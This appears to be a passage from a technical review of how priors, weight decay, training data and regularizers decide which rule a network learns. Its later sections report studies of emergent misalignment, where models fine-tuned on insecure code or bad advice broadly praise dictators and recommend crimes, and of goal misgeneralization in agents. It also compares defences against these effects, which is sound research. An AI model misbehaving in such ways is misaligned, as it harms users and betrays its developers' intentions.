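The two accounts can be combined. Pracher and colleagues show that training with weight decay and squared error leaves a small error on the training outputs even after every answer is right. This error is proportionally largest in the parts of the task that the current features represent worst, and it keeps changing the features. In their networks, the periodic features needed for modular addition kept developing long after training accuracy had levelled off.

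The timing of grokking can't show which account is right. Pracher and colleagues point out that linear models, whose features never change, also show a delay inversely proportional to the product of learning rate and weight decay. Ungrokking is more informative because the networks already had the right features, yet lost the general method when the dataset shrank. The efficiency account predicted this, and a shift from fixed to learned features doesn't by itself explain it. But the efficiency account can't explain why the networks of Prieto and colleagues generalized without a weight penalty. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suspect that gradient descent has a regularizing effect of its own. On this evidence, weight decay can determine whether a network memorizes or generalizes, but so can other aspects of training.

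### Comparing the volumes around the two solutions

Volume may also explain the switch, since it could favour the general method even without a penalty. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* that training moves from a memorizing solution with a high learning coefficient λ to a generalizing one with a lower λ. They derive formulas for a network with one hidden layer of K neurons, each of which squares its weighted sum.

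Their main theorem says that λ is half the number of locally distinguishable directions, meaning independent small changes to the weights that change the function. For addition modulo p, each neuron has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights. Doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four changes nothing, which leaves 3p − 1 directions per neuron. For the generalizing solution, this gives

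λ = K(3p − 1)/2

as long as the neurons are all different and not too numerous. For the memorizing solution, Cullen and colleagues treat the first layer as frozen at its random starting values, so only the output weights count. λ is then between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2.

With p = 53 and K = 1,024, as in their main experiment, the formulas give a λ of about 80,900 for the generalizing solution and between 2,800 and 27,100 for the memorizing one. If accurate, these figures favour the memorizing solution. But the memorizing figures may be too low because they ignore the first layer, and the generalizing figure is certainly too high for this task. It counts 161,792 directions, but the 2,809 possible pairs have only 148,877 output values, so some directions must change the function only on inputs that never occur. Like the weights on black corner pixels, these directions shouldn't add to λ. Cullen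 and colleagues call the formula a reference value and note that a trained network may effectively use fewer than K distinct neurons. With fewer than about 340, the generalizing λ would be below the upper figure for memorizing.

The case for a lower λ therefore depends on measurements. Cullen and colleagues trained this network from 100 random starts and estimated λ from the training data alone. The estimate rose to a peak while the network was still memorizing, then declined as validation accuracy climbed. The pattern was similar for other values of p, widths, learning rates, and weight decay strengths. The absolute values mean little, because changing the sampler's settings shifted the estimates by orders of magnitude. The baseline runs also used weight decay, so they don't show whether volume or the penalty favoured the general method.

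A lower λ doesn't always go with generalization. On a sine-wave task, Lakkapragada estimated a lower λ for a memorizing network than for a generalizing one, although the two had different architectures.

### Which solution is preferred, and when training reaches it

Cullen and colleagues distinguish which solution the posterior favours from when training moves to it. The free energy formula covers only which solution is favoured. The dataset stays the same throughout training, so the formula gives the same ranking of the two solutions at step 1,000 and step 33,000.

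Lakkapragada tested whether the free energy could predict the timing of the switch from memorizing to generalizing, known as grokking. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 showed grokking. The change in free energy was only weakly related to how long the switch took.

Cullen and colleagues found that larger learning rates shortened the memorizing phase and lowered the peak of λ. They suggest that larger steps steer training away from solutions with a high λ, but describe this as an interpretation. A larger learning rate also makes weight decay act faster, which could be a simpler explanation.

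### Held-out sums are not unfamiliar inputs

In these experiments, researchers split the pairs at random. With 1,882 training pairs modulo 97, each number appears about 19 times in each position, so a held-out pair is a new combination of numbers that the network has seen in training. If the training set left out 50 altogether, the weights that represent 50 would shrink to zero with weight decay, or keep their random starting values without weight decay. In either case, nothing in training would lead the network to the right answer for 50 + 3, even if it had learned the general method for all other numbers.

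Weight decay also doesn't guarantee the intended rule when two rules agree on every example the training distribution can produce. Suppose that in the model of Gning and Dohmatob, one of the other features also matched the label in every example, with a size of 1 instead of 0.01. The penalty for relying on the core feature alone would then be 200 times the penalty for relying on this other feature. Weight decay would favour the larger feature, and the trained model would make no errors on held-out examples from the same source.

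## Tasks where two rules agree in training and differ in testing

Researchers could identify the memorizing networks in the grokking experiments by testing them on held-out sums from the same source as the training data. But this kind of test can't distinguish two rules that agree on every input the source produces. To find out which rule training selects in that case, researchers build a training set that both rules fit, then test the networks on inputs where the rules disagree.

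### Counting brackets or matching them

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. Under the equal-count rule, a string is true if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nested rule also requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening one. The string "(())" is true under both rules, and "((()" is false under both. The rules differ only on strings like "())(", which are true under the equal-count rule but false under the nested rule, and the researchers kept all such strings out of the training data.

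About 16% of random strings of 20 brackets have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested, so the two rules agree in training only because the researchers filtered these strings out of the data.

The researchers trained 270 networks with one, two or three layers and weight decay settings of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. They ran each combination of settings 15 times, with different starting weights and data orders. All reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings from the training distribution. The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 separating strings and scored the answers by the nested rule, so a network that only counts gets 0%.

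| Layers | Networks | 0% (equal-count) | 90% or more (close to nested) | In between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 | 75 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 | 72 |

Overall, 24% of the networks followed the equal-count rule without exception and 10% came close to the nested rule. Only three networks rejected every string that separates the two rules. Many of the networks in between were clearly closer to one rule than the other.

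Another 18 networks, all with one layer, followed neither rule on the separating strings. They answered "true" if the first bracket was an opening one and "false" otherwise. This shortcut would mislabel half of the false strings in training, so the networks must have computed something else on the training data. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training and that the networks learned to override it only on familiar strings. Networks that fit the training data can therefore behave in ways that the task's designers didn't think of.

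### What weight decay, depth and chance changed

These 18 networks were all trained without weight decay, and made up 60% of the one-layer networks trained that way. With weight decay, every one-layer network learned the equal-count rule. In two-layer networks, weight decay favoured the nested rule instead, and at the strongest setting every network scored above 50%. In three-layer networks, weight decay again favoured the equal-count rule.

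So a Gaussian prior on the weights does not consistently favour either counting or matching. This fits the results on representation cost, where the number of weights in a chain changed which solution the penalty favoured. A rule's representation cost depends on the network that computes it. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that which rule is simplest depends on the settings.

This makes it hard to predict the outcome for a new architecture. The researchers tried to predict from depth, width and weight decay alone which networks would follow the nested rule. When the predictor's training data included networks with the same settings, it ranked a random network that followed the nested rule above a random one that didn't 95% of the time. For a combination of depth and weight decay missing from that data, it did so 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

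Looking inside the network worked better in unseen settings. Attention heads are the parts of a Transformer that gather information from different positions in the input. In some networks, a head tracked which brackets broke the nesting, even on ordinary strings. A predictor that only checked for such a head was right 73% of the time in the same kind of comparison.

Changing only the starting weights or only the order of the training examples could also move a network's accuracy on the separating strings by more than 90 percentage points. An exact posterior doesn't depend on the order of the examples. At best, a single training run is like one random draw from it, so even if the prior makes the nested rule probable, some runs will learn only to count.

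### Changing the data instead of the prior

In *Patterning*, George Wang and Daniel Murfet used the same task but changed the training data. Among solutions with the same loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower learning coefficient λ, which depends on the training distribution. Adding certain examples could therefore raise λ more for one rule than for the other, even if both rules label those examples correctly.

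To find such examples, the researchers took 30 of the networks that Li and colleagues had trained. They sampled weights near each network's own and measured the covariance between the loss on each of 1,024 training strings and the overall loss. They used this covariance to estimate how λ would change if the string became more common. They compared the three networks closest to the nested rule with the three closest to the equal-count rule, and picked the strings whose estimates differed most between the two groups.

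"Almost nested" strings, which were correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))", raised λ mainly for the nested networks. "Almost equal" strings, such as "))()", raised λ mainly for the equal-count networks. In these, one kind of bracket outnumbered the other by two, and the closing brackets were ahead for at least as much of the string as the opening ones. All of these strings are false under both rules.

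The researchers built two new training sets. In one, they replaced 36,600 of the 100,000 false strings with almost nested ones. In the other, they replaced a larger share with almost equal ones. They then trained 100 new networks on each version of the data:

| Training data | Mean accuracy on separating strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More almost nested strings | 0.004 |
| More almost equal strings | 0.497 |

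With more almost nested strings, all 100 networks learned to count. With more almost equal strings, the nested rule became more common, but the average network still accepted half of the separating strings. Wang and Murfet attribute the weaker effect to a difference in rarity. Almost equal strings are about seven times as common as almost nested ones among random strings, so the original data already contained more of them.

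### Whether the learning coefficient explains the result

The researchers also estimated λ for 15 of the existing networks on each version of the data. As they had predicted, adding more almost nested strings raised λ substantially in the nested networks and hardly changed it in the equal-count ones.

The other change moved the gap in favour of the nested rule, as Wang and Murfet had predicted, but λ did not change as they had expected. They expected the almost equal strings to raise λ in the equal-count networks. Instead, λ fell in all the networks, and it fell most in the nested ones. They suggest that their estimates hold only for tiny changes to the data, whereas they had replaced a large part of it.

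The argument also assumes that training finds the solutions that the posterior favours. The researchers call this a hypothesis, cite the million-network comparison by Mingard and colleagues as support, and regard their own results as further evidence. But a small difference in fit could have produced the same shift. Most of the nested networks follow their rule only approximately, and they may make less confident predictions on almost nested strings, which contain no error until the last two brackets. If their loss on these strings were higher by 0.001 nats per string, the total over 36,600 strings would be 36.6 nats against the nested rule, as much as a difference of 3 in λ with 200,000 examples. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the networks' losses on the new data as well as their λ.

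The new training data contained no separating strings, so neither rule was more accurate on it. But the researchers had used separating strings to identify which of the existing networks followed the nesting rule and which only counted. Like engineers who design priors for unfamiliar inputs, they had to know in advance where the two solutions would disagree.

*Patterning* applies the same method to a language model with three million parameters, targeting a mechanism that completes a repeated sequence by copying what followed the earlier occurrence. When the researchers gave zero weight to the words that most involved this mechanism, it hardly formed. When they gave those words four times the normal weight, it formed earlier. This is less surprising than the bracket result, because a model that is never rewarded for predicting repetitions is unlikely to learn to predict them.

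### Two rules for forming a question

Forming questions in English is a similar case. To turn "The dog does chase the cats that can swim" into a question, a speaker moves the auxiliary verb "does" to the front. A linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, and a hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both produce the correct question here. But for "The dog that can swim does bark", the linear rule gives "Can the dog that swim does bark?", while the hierarchical rule gives "Does the dog that can swim bark?"

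Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, trained Transformers from scratch on questions that fit both rules and on sentences to copy unchanged, which made up half of the training examples. Some of the copied sentences had the same structure as the one about the barking dog, so the training data contained this structure but never a question formed from it.

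The choice of loss had a large effect. When the network had to predict every word of the original sentence and the question, it picked the main clause's auxiliary 76% of the time on sentences where the two rules differ, averaged over five runs, and some runs reached 100%. When the loss covered only the words of the question, the best average was 60%, even after the researchers tried many network sizes. Other training objectives, such as filling in a missing auxiliary, did worse on this task. For German questions and for passive sentences, however, a loss on the output alone could work as well as a loss on both input and output.

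All of these networks were almost perfect on new sentences like those in their training data. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the structure of a sentence helps to predict its words, so a network trained to predict whole sentences learns this structure and also uses it to form questions. A designer can therefore influence which rule a network learns by adding a task that doesn't require choosing between the rules.

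The researchers also found both rules inside the same network. Partway through training, one network followed the hierarchical rule on 30% of the separating sentences. Switching off selected attention heads produced one smaller network that always followed the hierarchical rule and another that always followed the linear one. Both subnetworks remained detectable for most of the training, even as the full network came to favour the hierarchical rule. When the researchers added 10,000 examples that only the hierarchical rule fits, they could no longer find a linear subnetwork. Selection on ambiguous data can therefore be a gradual shift in the balance between two coexisting mechanisms.

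### Which grammar has the higher posterior

To explain the preference for the hierarchical rule, Ahuja and colleagues compared grammars by their posterior probability, with the prior on grammars instead of on weights. They used a simpler task, in which the network chooses between a singular and a plural verb. In "the zebra near the yaks", the hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with "zebra", and the linear rule makes it agree with "yaks", the nearest noun.

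They wrote one grammar for each rule and added two extremes for comparison. One of these simply lists every sentence type in the training data, where a type is a sequence of word classes such as article, singular noun and verb. The other allows any word class to follow any other. The prior makes a grammar less probable with every symbol and every production rule it contains. The table gives natural logarithms, so higher values are better:

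| Grammar | Log prior (120 types) | Log-likelihood (120 types) | Sum (120 types) | Sum (12 types) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| List of all types | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| Any class after any other | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

With 120 sentence types in the training data, the hierarchical grammar has the highest posterior. It fits slightly worse than the linear one but is much simpler. Transformers trained on these data chose the hierarchically correct verb almost every time. With only 12 types, the grammar without any real structure has the highest posterior, and Transformers chose the correct verb only about half the time. This match between the posteriors and the Transformers' choices supports the Bayesian account, although it comes from two datasets. Ahuja and colleagues call it a correlation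 and do not claim that the networks contain such grammars.

They also varied the strength of the prior over a wide range, and with 120 types the hierarchical grammar always scored better than the linear one. The result depends much more on how the evidence is counted. The likelihood in the table counts each sentence type once. On 120 types, the linear grammar fits better by 23 nats, but the prior favours the hierarchical grammar by 252 nats. If every type counted 11 times, the linear grammar's better fit would cancel the hierarchical grammar's advantage from the prior. The networks trained on 50,000 sentences, or about 417 per type. If each of these sentences counted separately, the list of all types would score best by a wide margin.

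Ahuja and colleagues count types because they want to compare abstract structures rather than word frequencies, following earlier work on how children learn language. This choice is reasonable for a linguist, but it also keeps the prior influential. If each sentence counted as a new observation, the posterior would no longer favor the simpler grammar, yet the Transformers still favored it.

### Sentences that tip the balance

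The larger set of sentence types also contained relative clauses such as "that can swim", which the smaller set lacked. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) investigated which property of the data matters. They trained networks from 50 random seeds on each version of the question task, changing only the sentences to be copied.

None of the 50 networks learned the hierarchical rule when there were no sentences to copy, or when the relative clause always came at the end, as in the sentence about the cats. The networks strongly favoured the hierarchical rule when the clause always came in the middle, as in the sentence about the barking dog. This arrangement, called centre embedding, separates the subject from its verb, so a network that relies on neighbouring words predicts the verb badly. The questions were the same in all versions and fit both rules.

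Like the almost nested strings, the copied sentences led the network to one rule without showing the correct answer for any input on which the two rules disagree. In both tasks, the choice of data had a stronger and more predictable effect than weight decay had in the bracket task. But the mechanism may be different, since centre-embedded sentences directly favour learning sentence structure.

When the training data mixed both kinds of sentence, the outcome depended on the random seed. Qin and colleagues measured accuracy on separating sentences every 2,000 steps. The runs that stabilized always ended near 0% or near 100%. Others swung back and forth between the rules until the end of training, while their accuracy on ordinary sentences stayed perfect. Both rules give the same questions in training, so training errors can't correct a drift from one rule to the other. Stopping such a run a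 few thousand steps later could therefore produce a model with the opposite behaviour.

Li and colleagues examined 79 question-forming networks that had the same architecture, were trained without weight decay, and differed essentially only in their random seeds. These networks also separated into a group that followed the linear rule and a group that followed the hierarchical rule. A network can therefore come to follow one rule consistently without any penalty on its weights.

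### Working out an answer or looking it up

A composite function applies one operation after another, for example "add 3" and then "add 5". Suppose the training data cover every pair of operations except one. A network can fit these data by carrying out the two steps, or by storing a separate answer for each pair. The two solutions differ only on the missing pair. *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions by Reasoning or Memorizing* (2024) reports that the starting weights are critical to whether a Transformer reasons or memorizes in such tasks.

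A linear model illustrates how the starting weights and weight decay can matter. Let there be ten operations, each of which adds a fixed number, and let these numbers average zero. For operation i followed by operation j, the model's output is

aᵢ + bⱼ + cᵢⱼ

where aᵢ and bⱼ carry out the two steps and cᵢⱼ is a stored entry for that particular pair. Training covers 99 of the 100 ordered pairs.

If all the weights start at zero, gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest squared norm, which weak weight decay also selects. On the missing pair, this solution's output is 89% of the correct value. The solution relies mostly on the steps because each aᵢ and bⱼ contributes to many pairs, while a stored entry contributes to only one.

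Now let the weights start at random values with standard deviation s. The stored entry for the missing pair never receives a gradient, so without weight decay it keeps its starting value. This adds a random error of roughly s to the model's answer. If s is large compared with the correct answers, the model fits all 99 training pairs but is useless on the missing one. Weight decay would gradually remove this error.

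But weight decay doesn't always favour carrying out the steps. If the model multiplies every stored entry by 10 before adding it, storing an answer takes much smaller weights. Weight decay then selects a solution that gives only 7% of the correct answer on the missing pair. With 100 operations instead of ten, the figure rises to about 49%, because each step now helps with more pairs. This resembles the critical dataset size in grokking, where additional examples increased the size of the weights needed for memorizing but not for the general method.

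### Going right or going to the coin

Two different goals can also fit an agent's training equally well. Levine describes the standard example of goal misgeneralization, in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a video game to collect a coin that was always at the right end of the level. The agent learned to move right. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent still moved through the level competently, but not towards the coin.

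Wang and Murfet suggest that volume could explain such failures. In a similar environment, an agent gets a reward for reaching cheese that is usually in a corner. Going to the corner may be the simpler policy, with a lower λ, and the posterior can then favour it even if it earns slightly less reward. Wang and Murfet propose adding training data that raise the λ of the unwanted policy, as in the bracket task, but they have not tried this with agents.

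Levine turns the coin example into an open mathematical problem by reducing it to one dimension. A network learns by gradient descent to imitate an agent that plays optimally. The policies "move right" and "go to the coin" agree as long as the coin is at the right end. The problem is to find the probability, over random starting weights, that the trained network still moves right in a state where the two policies disagree.

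Which rule a linear policy learns is known to depend on how the designer encodes the input, not on the starting weights. Suppose the policy receives two numbers, the direction of the coin (1 for right, −1 for left) and a constant. It multiplies each by a weight and moves right if the sum is positive. During training the coin is always on the right, so neither number changes, and the same ambiguity arises as in the two-input model.

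If the constant is 2, gradient descent drives the weights towards the direction (1, 2). With the coin on the left, the sum is then proportional to −1 + 4 = 3, so the agent walks away from the coin. If the designer instead encodes the coin's direction as 2 or −2 and sets the constant to 1, the weights approach the direction (2, 1). The sum is then proportional to −4 + 1 = −3, so the agent goes to the coin. The weights keep growing during training, so their starting values lose their influence.

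Levine also considers making the coin's position random in a small fraction of the training episodes. These episodes favor going to the coin over moving right, but a regularizer can outweigh them. One example uses the policy with a constant of 2 and adds weight decay with coefficient γ to the average loss. If the coin is on the left in 1% of the training examples, the policy that minimizes the penalized loss goes to the coin as long as γ is below about 0.0028. At 0.1%, that threshold falls to about 0.0002. With γ = 0.0005, the agent would therefore go to the coin at 1% and move right at 0.1%, and more data in the same proportions would not change this.

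For a network with a hidden layer, the answer could depend on ε, the encoding and the number of hidden neurons. Levine notes that the standard theories of infinitely wide networks give the same answer as the linear policy if their convergence assumptions hold. The problem is open for networks of finite width, even with two hidden neurons and a coin that never moves.

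## Regularizers that shape how fine-tuned language models generalize

The networks in the bracket and question tasks started from random weights. Engineers fine-tuning a large language model instead start with one that already answers most prompts sensibly, and train it on perhaps a few thousand examples. Those examples don't determine how the model will behave on most other prompts, so the original model acts as a prior. Engineers can strengthen its influence by penalizing departures from it.

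### A penalty on departing from the original model

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a scoring rule gives each answer a reward r, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the original model gives answer y to prompt x, and π(y|x) the same probability for the model in training. With a divergence penalty, training maximizes

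average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over the new model's answers. It is zero when the two models agree, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof of where the maximum lies. Define

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for log π₀ and substituting it into the objective gives

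β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. It has the form of Bayes' rule, with π₀ as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood, as Korbak and colleagues pointed out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). But this prior is a distribution over answers, not over weights as in earlier sections.

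For any two answers to the same prompt, the formula gives

new log odds = original log odds + (difference in reward)/β

Suppose the original model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If both receive the same reward, the odds stay at 9 to 1, just as exact ties in the likelihood preserve the proportions of a prior. The rarer answer becomes the more probable one only if its reward is higher by more than β · ln 9, or about 2.2β. With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.22 is enough, and a gap of 1 makes the originally rarer answer about 2,400 times as probable as the other.

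GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the optimum of the penalized objective is often concentrated on a few answers, although engineers often hope the penalty will keep answers varied. They name weak penalties and equal rewards as common causes. In the example, equal rewards leave the 9 to 1 imbalance unchanged, and with β = 0.01 a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the concentration to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the penalty only counteracts.

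The Bayesian formula describes the exact optimum of the objective, but training may not reach that optimum. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference in practice compared with stopping training once the model reaches a given divergence. The formula may therefore explain only a small part of how a particular model turned out.

### Prompts that training never uses

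Both the reward and the penalty are averages over the training prompts. If a prompt about holidays never appears in training, the model's answers to it don't affect the objective. The objective therefore doesn't imply that the model will keep its original answers to such prompts.

In practice, those answers do change, because the same weights produce the answers to all prompts. How they change depends on which of many possible weight settings training finds. An engineer who wants to preserve the original behaviour on holiday prompts can apply the penalty to some of those prompts, even without rewarding the answers.

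### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

The best-studied example of such a change is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on harmful answers in one narrow area starts to misbehave in many others. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in response to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the rate of misbehavior was 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on a broader set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. Other researchers produced the same effect with bad medical or financial advice.

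In late 2025, Betley and colleagues described a wider pattern called weird generalization. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, summarize it as narrow behaviour in the fine-tuning data generalizing to broader behaviour.

A model can fit a dataset of bad financial advice by giving bad advice only about money, or about everything. Soligo, Turner, Nanda and colleagues compared these narrow and general solutions. Ordinary fine-tuning produced the general one, and adding a KL penalty produced the narrow one. According to the summary of this work in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025), the general solution required a smaller change to the weights and was more stable. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) describes it as having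 the lower loss. When training continued without the penalty, the broad misbehaviour soon returned.

All three differences favour the general solution. A prior centred on the original weights favours it because it changes them less. If "more stable" means that small changes to the weights raise the loss less, the general solution is also surrounded by a larger volume of low-loss weights. Its lower loss means that the two solutions don't fit the data equally well, so more data of the same kind would strengthen the preference for it. The comparison doesn't show which of these reasons matters most.

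A toy model with two weights, a general weight g and a narrow weight n, shows how the penalty and its removal could have these effects. Both weights start at zero. The model's tendency to give bad advice is 3g + n on financial prompts and 3g on all others. The factor of 3 represents a general pattern of bad behaviour that pretraining has already made easy to activate. If the training data require 3g + n = 1, gradient descent ends at g = 0.3 and n = 0.1, so the tendency on other prompts is 0.9. The narrow solution, g = 0 and n = 1, has ten times the squared norm.

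A strong penalty on changes in the answers to other prompts holds g near zero, so training has to use n. If the engineer then removes the penalty and continues training with cross-entropy loss, the tendency keeps growing because growth still lowers the loss. 90% of each further increase on financial prompts now comes from g and spreads to all other prompts.

Zhang and colleagues tried to reach the narrow solution without a penalty. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and varied how the step size changed during training, including schedules in which it repeatedly rose and fell. No run behaved clearly better on general questions than another run with a similar or higher training loss. This suggests that the narrow solution is hard to find by chance, though the experiment used only one dataset and only low-rank fine-tuning, which restricts how the weights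 can change.

### What several regularizers achieve and cost

Kaczér and colleagues compared methods that a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of about 6,000 subtly harmful answers each, covering code, law, medicine and security. Another language model judged the answers to general questions and to held-out questions from the training domain. A good method lowers the rate of harmful answers to general questions (the first rate below) but leaves the rate for held-out questions (the second) high, because the customer's data train the model to give harmful answers in that domain. The figures are averages over the four datasets, with one run for each dataset and method.

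| Added during fine-tuning | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained domain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Penalty on changes in internal activity | 18.8% | 36.0% |
| Steering towards an "evil" direction | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| Instruction to be evil | 11.5% | 34.6% |
| 5% selected safe examples | 1.0% | 36.3% |

The KL penalty reduced broad misalignment by more than 90%, but it also nearly halved the behaviour the data were meant to teach. Kaczér and colleagues applied the penalty to the fine-tuning examples, so it directly opposed the intended change. The penalty on internal activity left both rates almost unchanged. They may have set it too weak to constrain training.

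The KL penalty can also prevent a model from learning harmless tasks. In one test, the researchers changed the meanings of arithmetic operators, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on these problems, but with the penalty the model got at most 1% right. The penalty did not reduce accuracy on questions in Faroese, which was 45% with it and 42% without it.

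Part of the explanation may be how improbable the right answer was under the original model. Suppose the data always give one answer, and training minimizes the cross-entropy loss plus 0.1 · KL(π ‖ π₀). An answer with an original probability of 0.001 can still reach 97%, but one that started at one in ten billion reaches only 44% at the optimum. As with weight decay at a fixed γ, more examples don't weaken the penalty's effect.

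Mixing in safe examples worked best overall. Kaczér and colleagues chose examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. Like the researchers in the bracket task, they changed the data instead of the prior. Randomly chosen safe examples also reduced broad misalignment, but larger amounts made the model's answers less coherent.

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven methods in *Selective Generalization* and ranked them differently. Adding examples of aligned behaviour to the training data was not enough, and a KL penalty computed on such examples did better than more sophisticated methods. The penalty's success fits the point about unused prompts, since computing it on these examples makes it cover the behaviour that engineers want to keep. They still found a consistent trade-off between capabilities and alignment.

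### Blocking particular features

A penalty can also target the parts of a network that seem to produce the misbehaviour. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which decomposes a network's internal activity into many separate features. They identified 20 features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. During fine-tuning, they penalized changes in these features only in the direction associated with misalignment.

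They had found the features using bad financial advice, and the same features worked in six other domains. On average, broad misalignment fell by 93%. The rate at which the model gave the intended bad advice fell by about 4% in relative terms, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. In their tests, this trade-off was better than those from a KL penalty, steering or prompt changes.

With longer training, misalignment gradually returned even when the penalty was strong. Freezing the layers after the penalized one did not prevent this. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found new features in the same layer that could also control misalignment, and penalizing them along with the original 20 kept misalignment lower. A penalty on one set of features therefore raises the representation cost of misbehaviour only until the model learns to misbehave through other features. A KL penalty doesn't have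 this weakness on the prompts it covers, because it depends on the model's answers and not on how the network computes them.

Before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Nadaf had it process the same answers twice, with an instruction that described the speaker first as reckless and then as careful. The differences in the model's internal activity define a small set of directions, called a persona subspace. Removing all activity in this subspace throughout fine-tuning lowered broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing activity in a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%.

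But the model also failed to learn the narrow task. The share of answers that followed the harmful training data fell from 90% to zero, although Nadaf had required it to stay within five percentage points. He notes that both measures use the same alignment scores, so any method that improves alignment everywhere will also appear to stop the model from learning the narrow task. The result shows that the subspace matters for the misbehaviour, but it is not an example of selecting the narrow solution over the general one.

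Concept ablation fine-tuning, a method by Casademunt and colleagues, also removes chosen directions during training and restores them afterwards. Drake and Eberstadt report that it reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B.

### Why steering towards bad behaviour can prevent it

In Kaczér and colleagues' comparison, adding an "evil" direction to the network's activity during training almost eliminated broad misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt instead steered a model away from such a direction while training it on bad medical advice, broad misalignment rose from about 24% to 50%. The increase occurred with three random seeds, and steering in random directions did not raise the rate.

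A simple sum can explain both results. Suppose the data require an activity of 1 along the evil direction, and the engineer adds s to what the weights produce. Training then moves the weights until they produce 1 − s. With s = 1 they produce 0, and the model behaves well once the engineer stops adding s. With s = −1 they produce 2, and the model then misbehaves more than it would have without the intervention. Removing the direction entirely, as Nadaf did, gives the weights nothing to compensate for.

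Steering can also reduce performance on the intended task. When Kaczér and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a smaller Qwen model school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 91%. When they steered the model towards the evil direction with the strength used in their main comparison, accuracy fell to 38%. With a KL penalty, accuracy was 88%.

### Staying close to the original weights

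Ordinary weight decay pulls weights towards zero. Engineers can instead add the penalty γ‖w − w₀‖², which pulls them towards the original weights, w₀, and corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on w₀. In the toy model, this penalty favours the general solution because that solution requires the smaller change from w₀.

Drake and Eberstadt included such a penalty in their experiments on Qwen2.5 models. They conclude that the size of the weight change does not explain which fine-tuned models misbehave broadly, and that its structure matters more. When they fine-tuned all the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code, 0.3% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. The rate was 3.4% when they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) on the same data.

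LoRA freezes each original weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a matrix with 5,120 rows and columns, a rank of 32 leaves about 330,000 adjustable numbers instead of 26 million. This restriction acts like a prior that gives zero density to every change of rank above 32. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that such a restricted change can lower the loss most easily by using a general pattern already in the model, whereas full fine-tuning has enough freedom to learn only the insecure code.

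The effect of the restriction varied by dataset. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced broad misalignment too, at a rate above 20%. The two methods also used different step sizes in the insecure-code experiment, and the researchers studied only one family of models.

The original network also affects volume. In *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026) use a linear approximation of the network around its original weights to prove that the learning coefficient λ of a low-rank change depends on the frozen weights. These weights determine which low-rank changes affect the network's outputs on the data. Two models fine-tuned with the same method on the same data can therefore have different values of λ.

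### Whether the model infers who wrote the data

Many researchers explain emergent misalignment in Bayesian terms. On this view, a pretrained model has learned to imitate many kinds of author, and bad advice in the fine-tuning data is evidence about which kind to imitate. Suppose the model initially assigns a probability of 98% to a careful author, 0.5% to one who is reckless only about money, and 1.5% to one who is reckless about everything. Bad financial advice rules out the careful author but fits the other two equally well. Their odds stay at 1 to 3, so the probability of the author who is reckless about everything rises to 75%.

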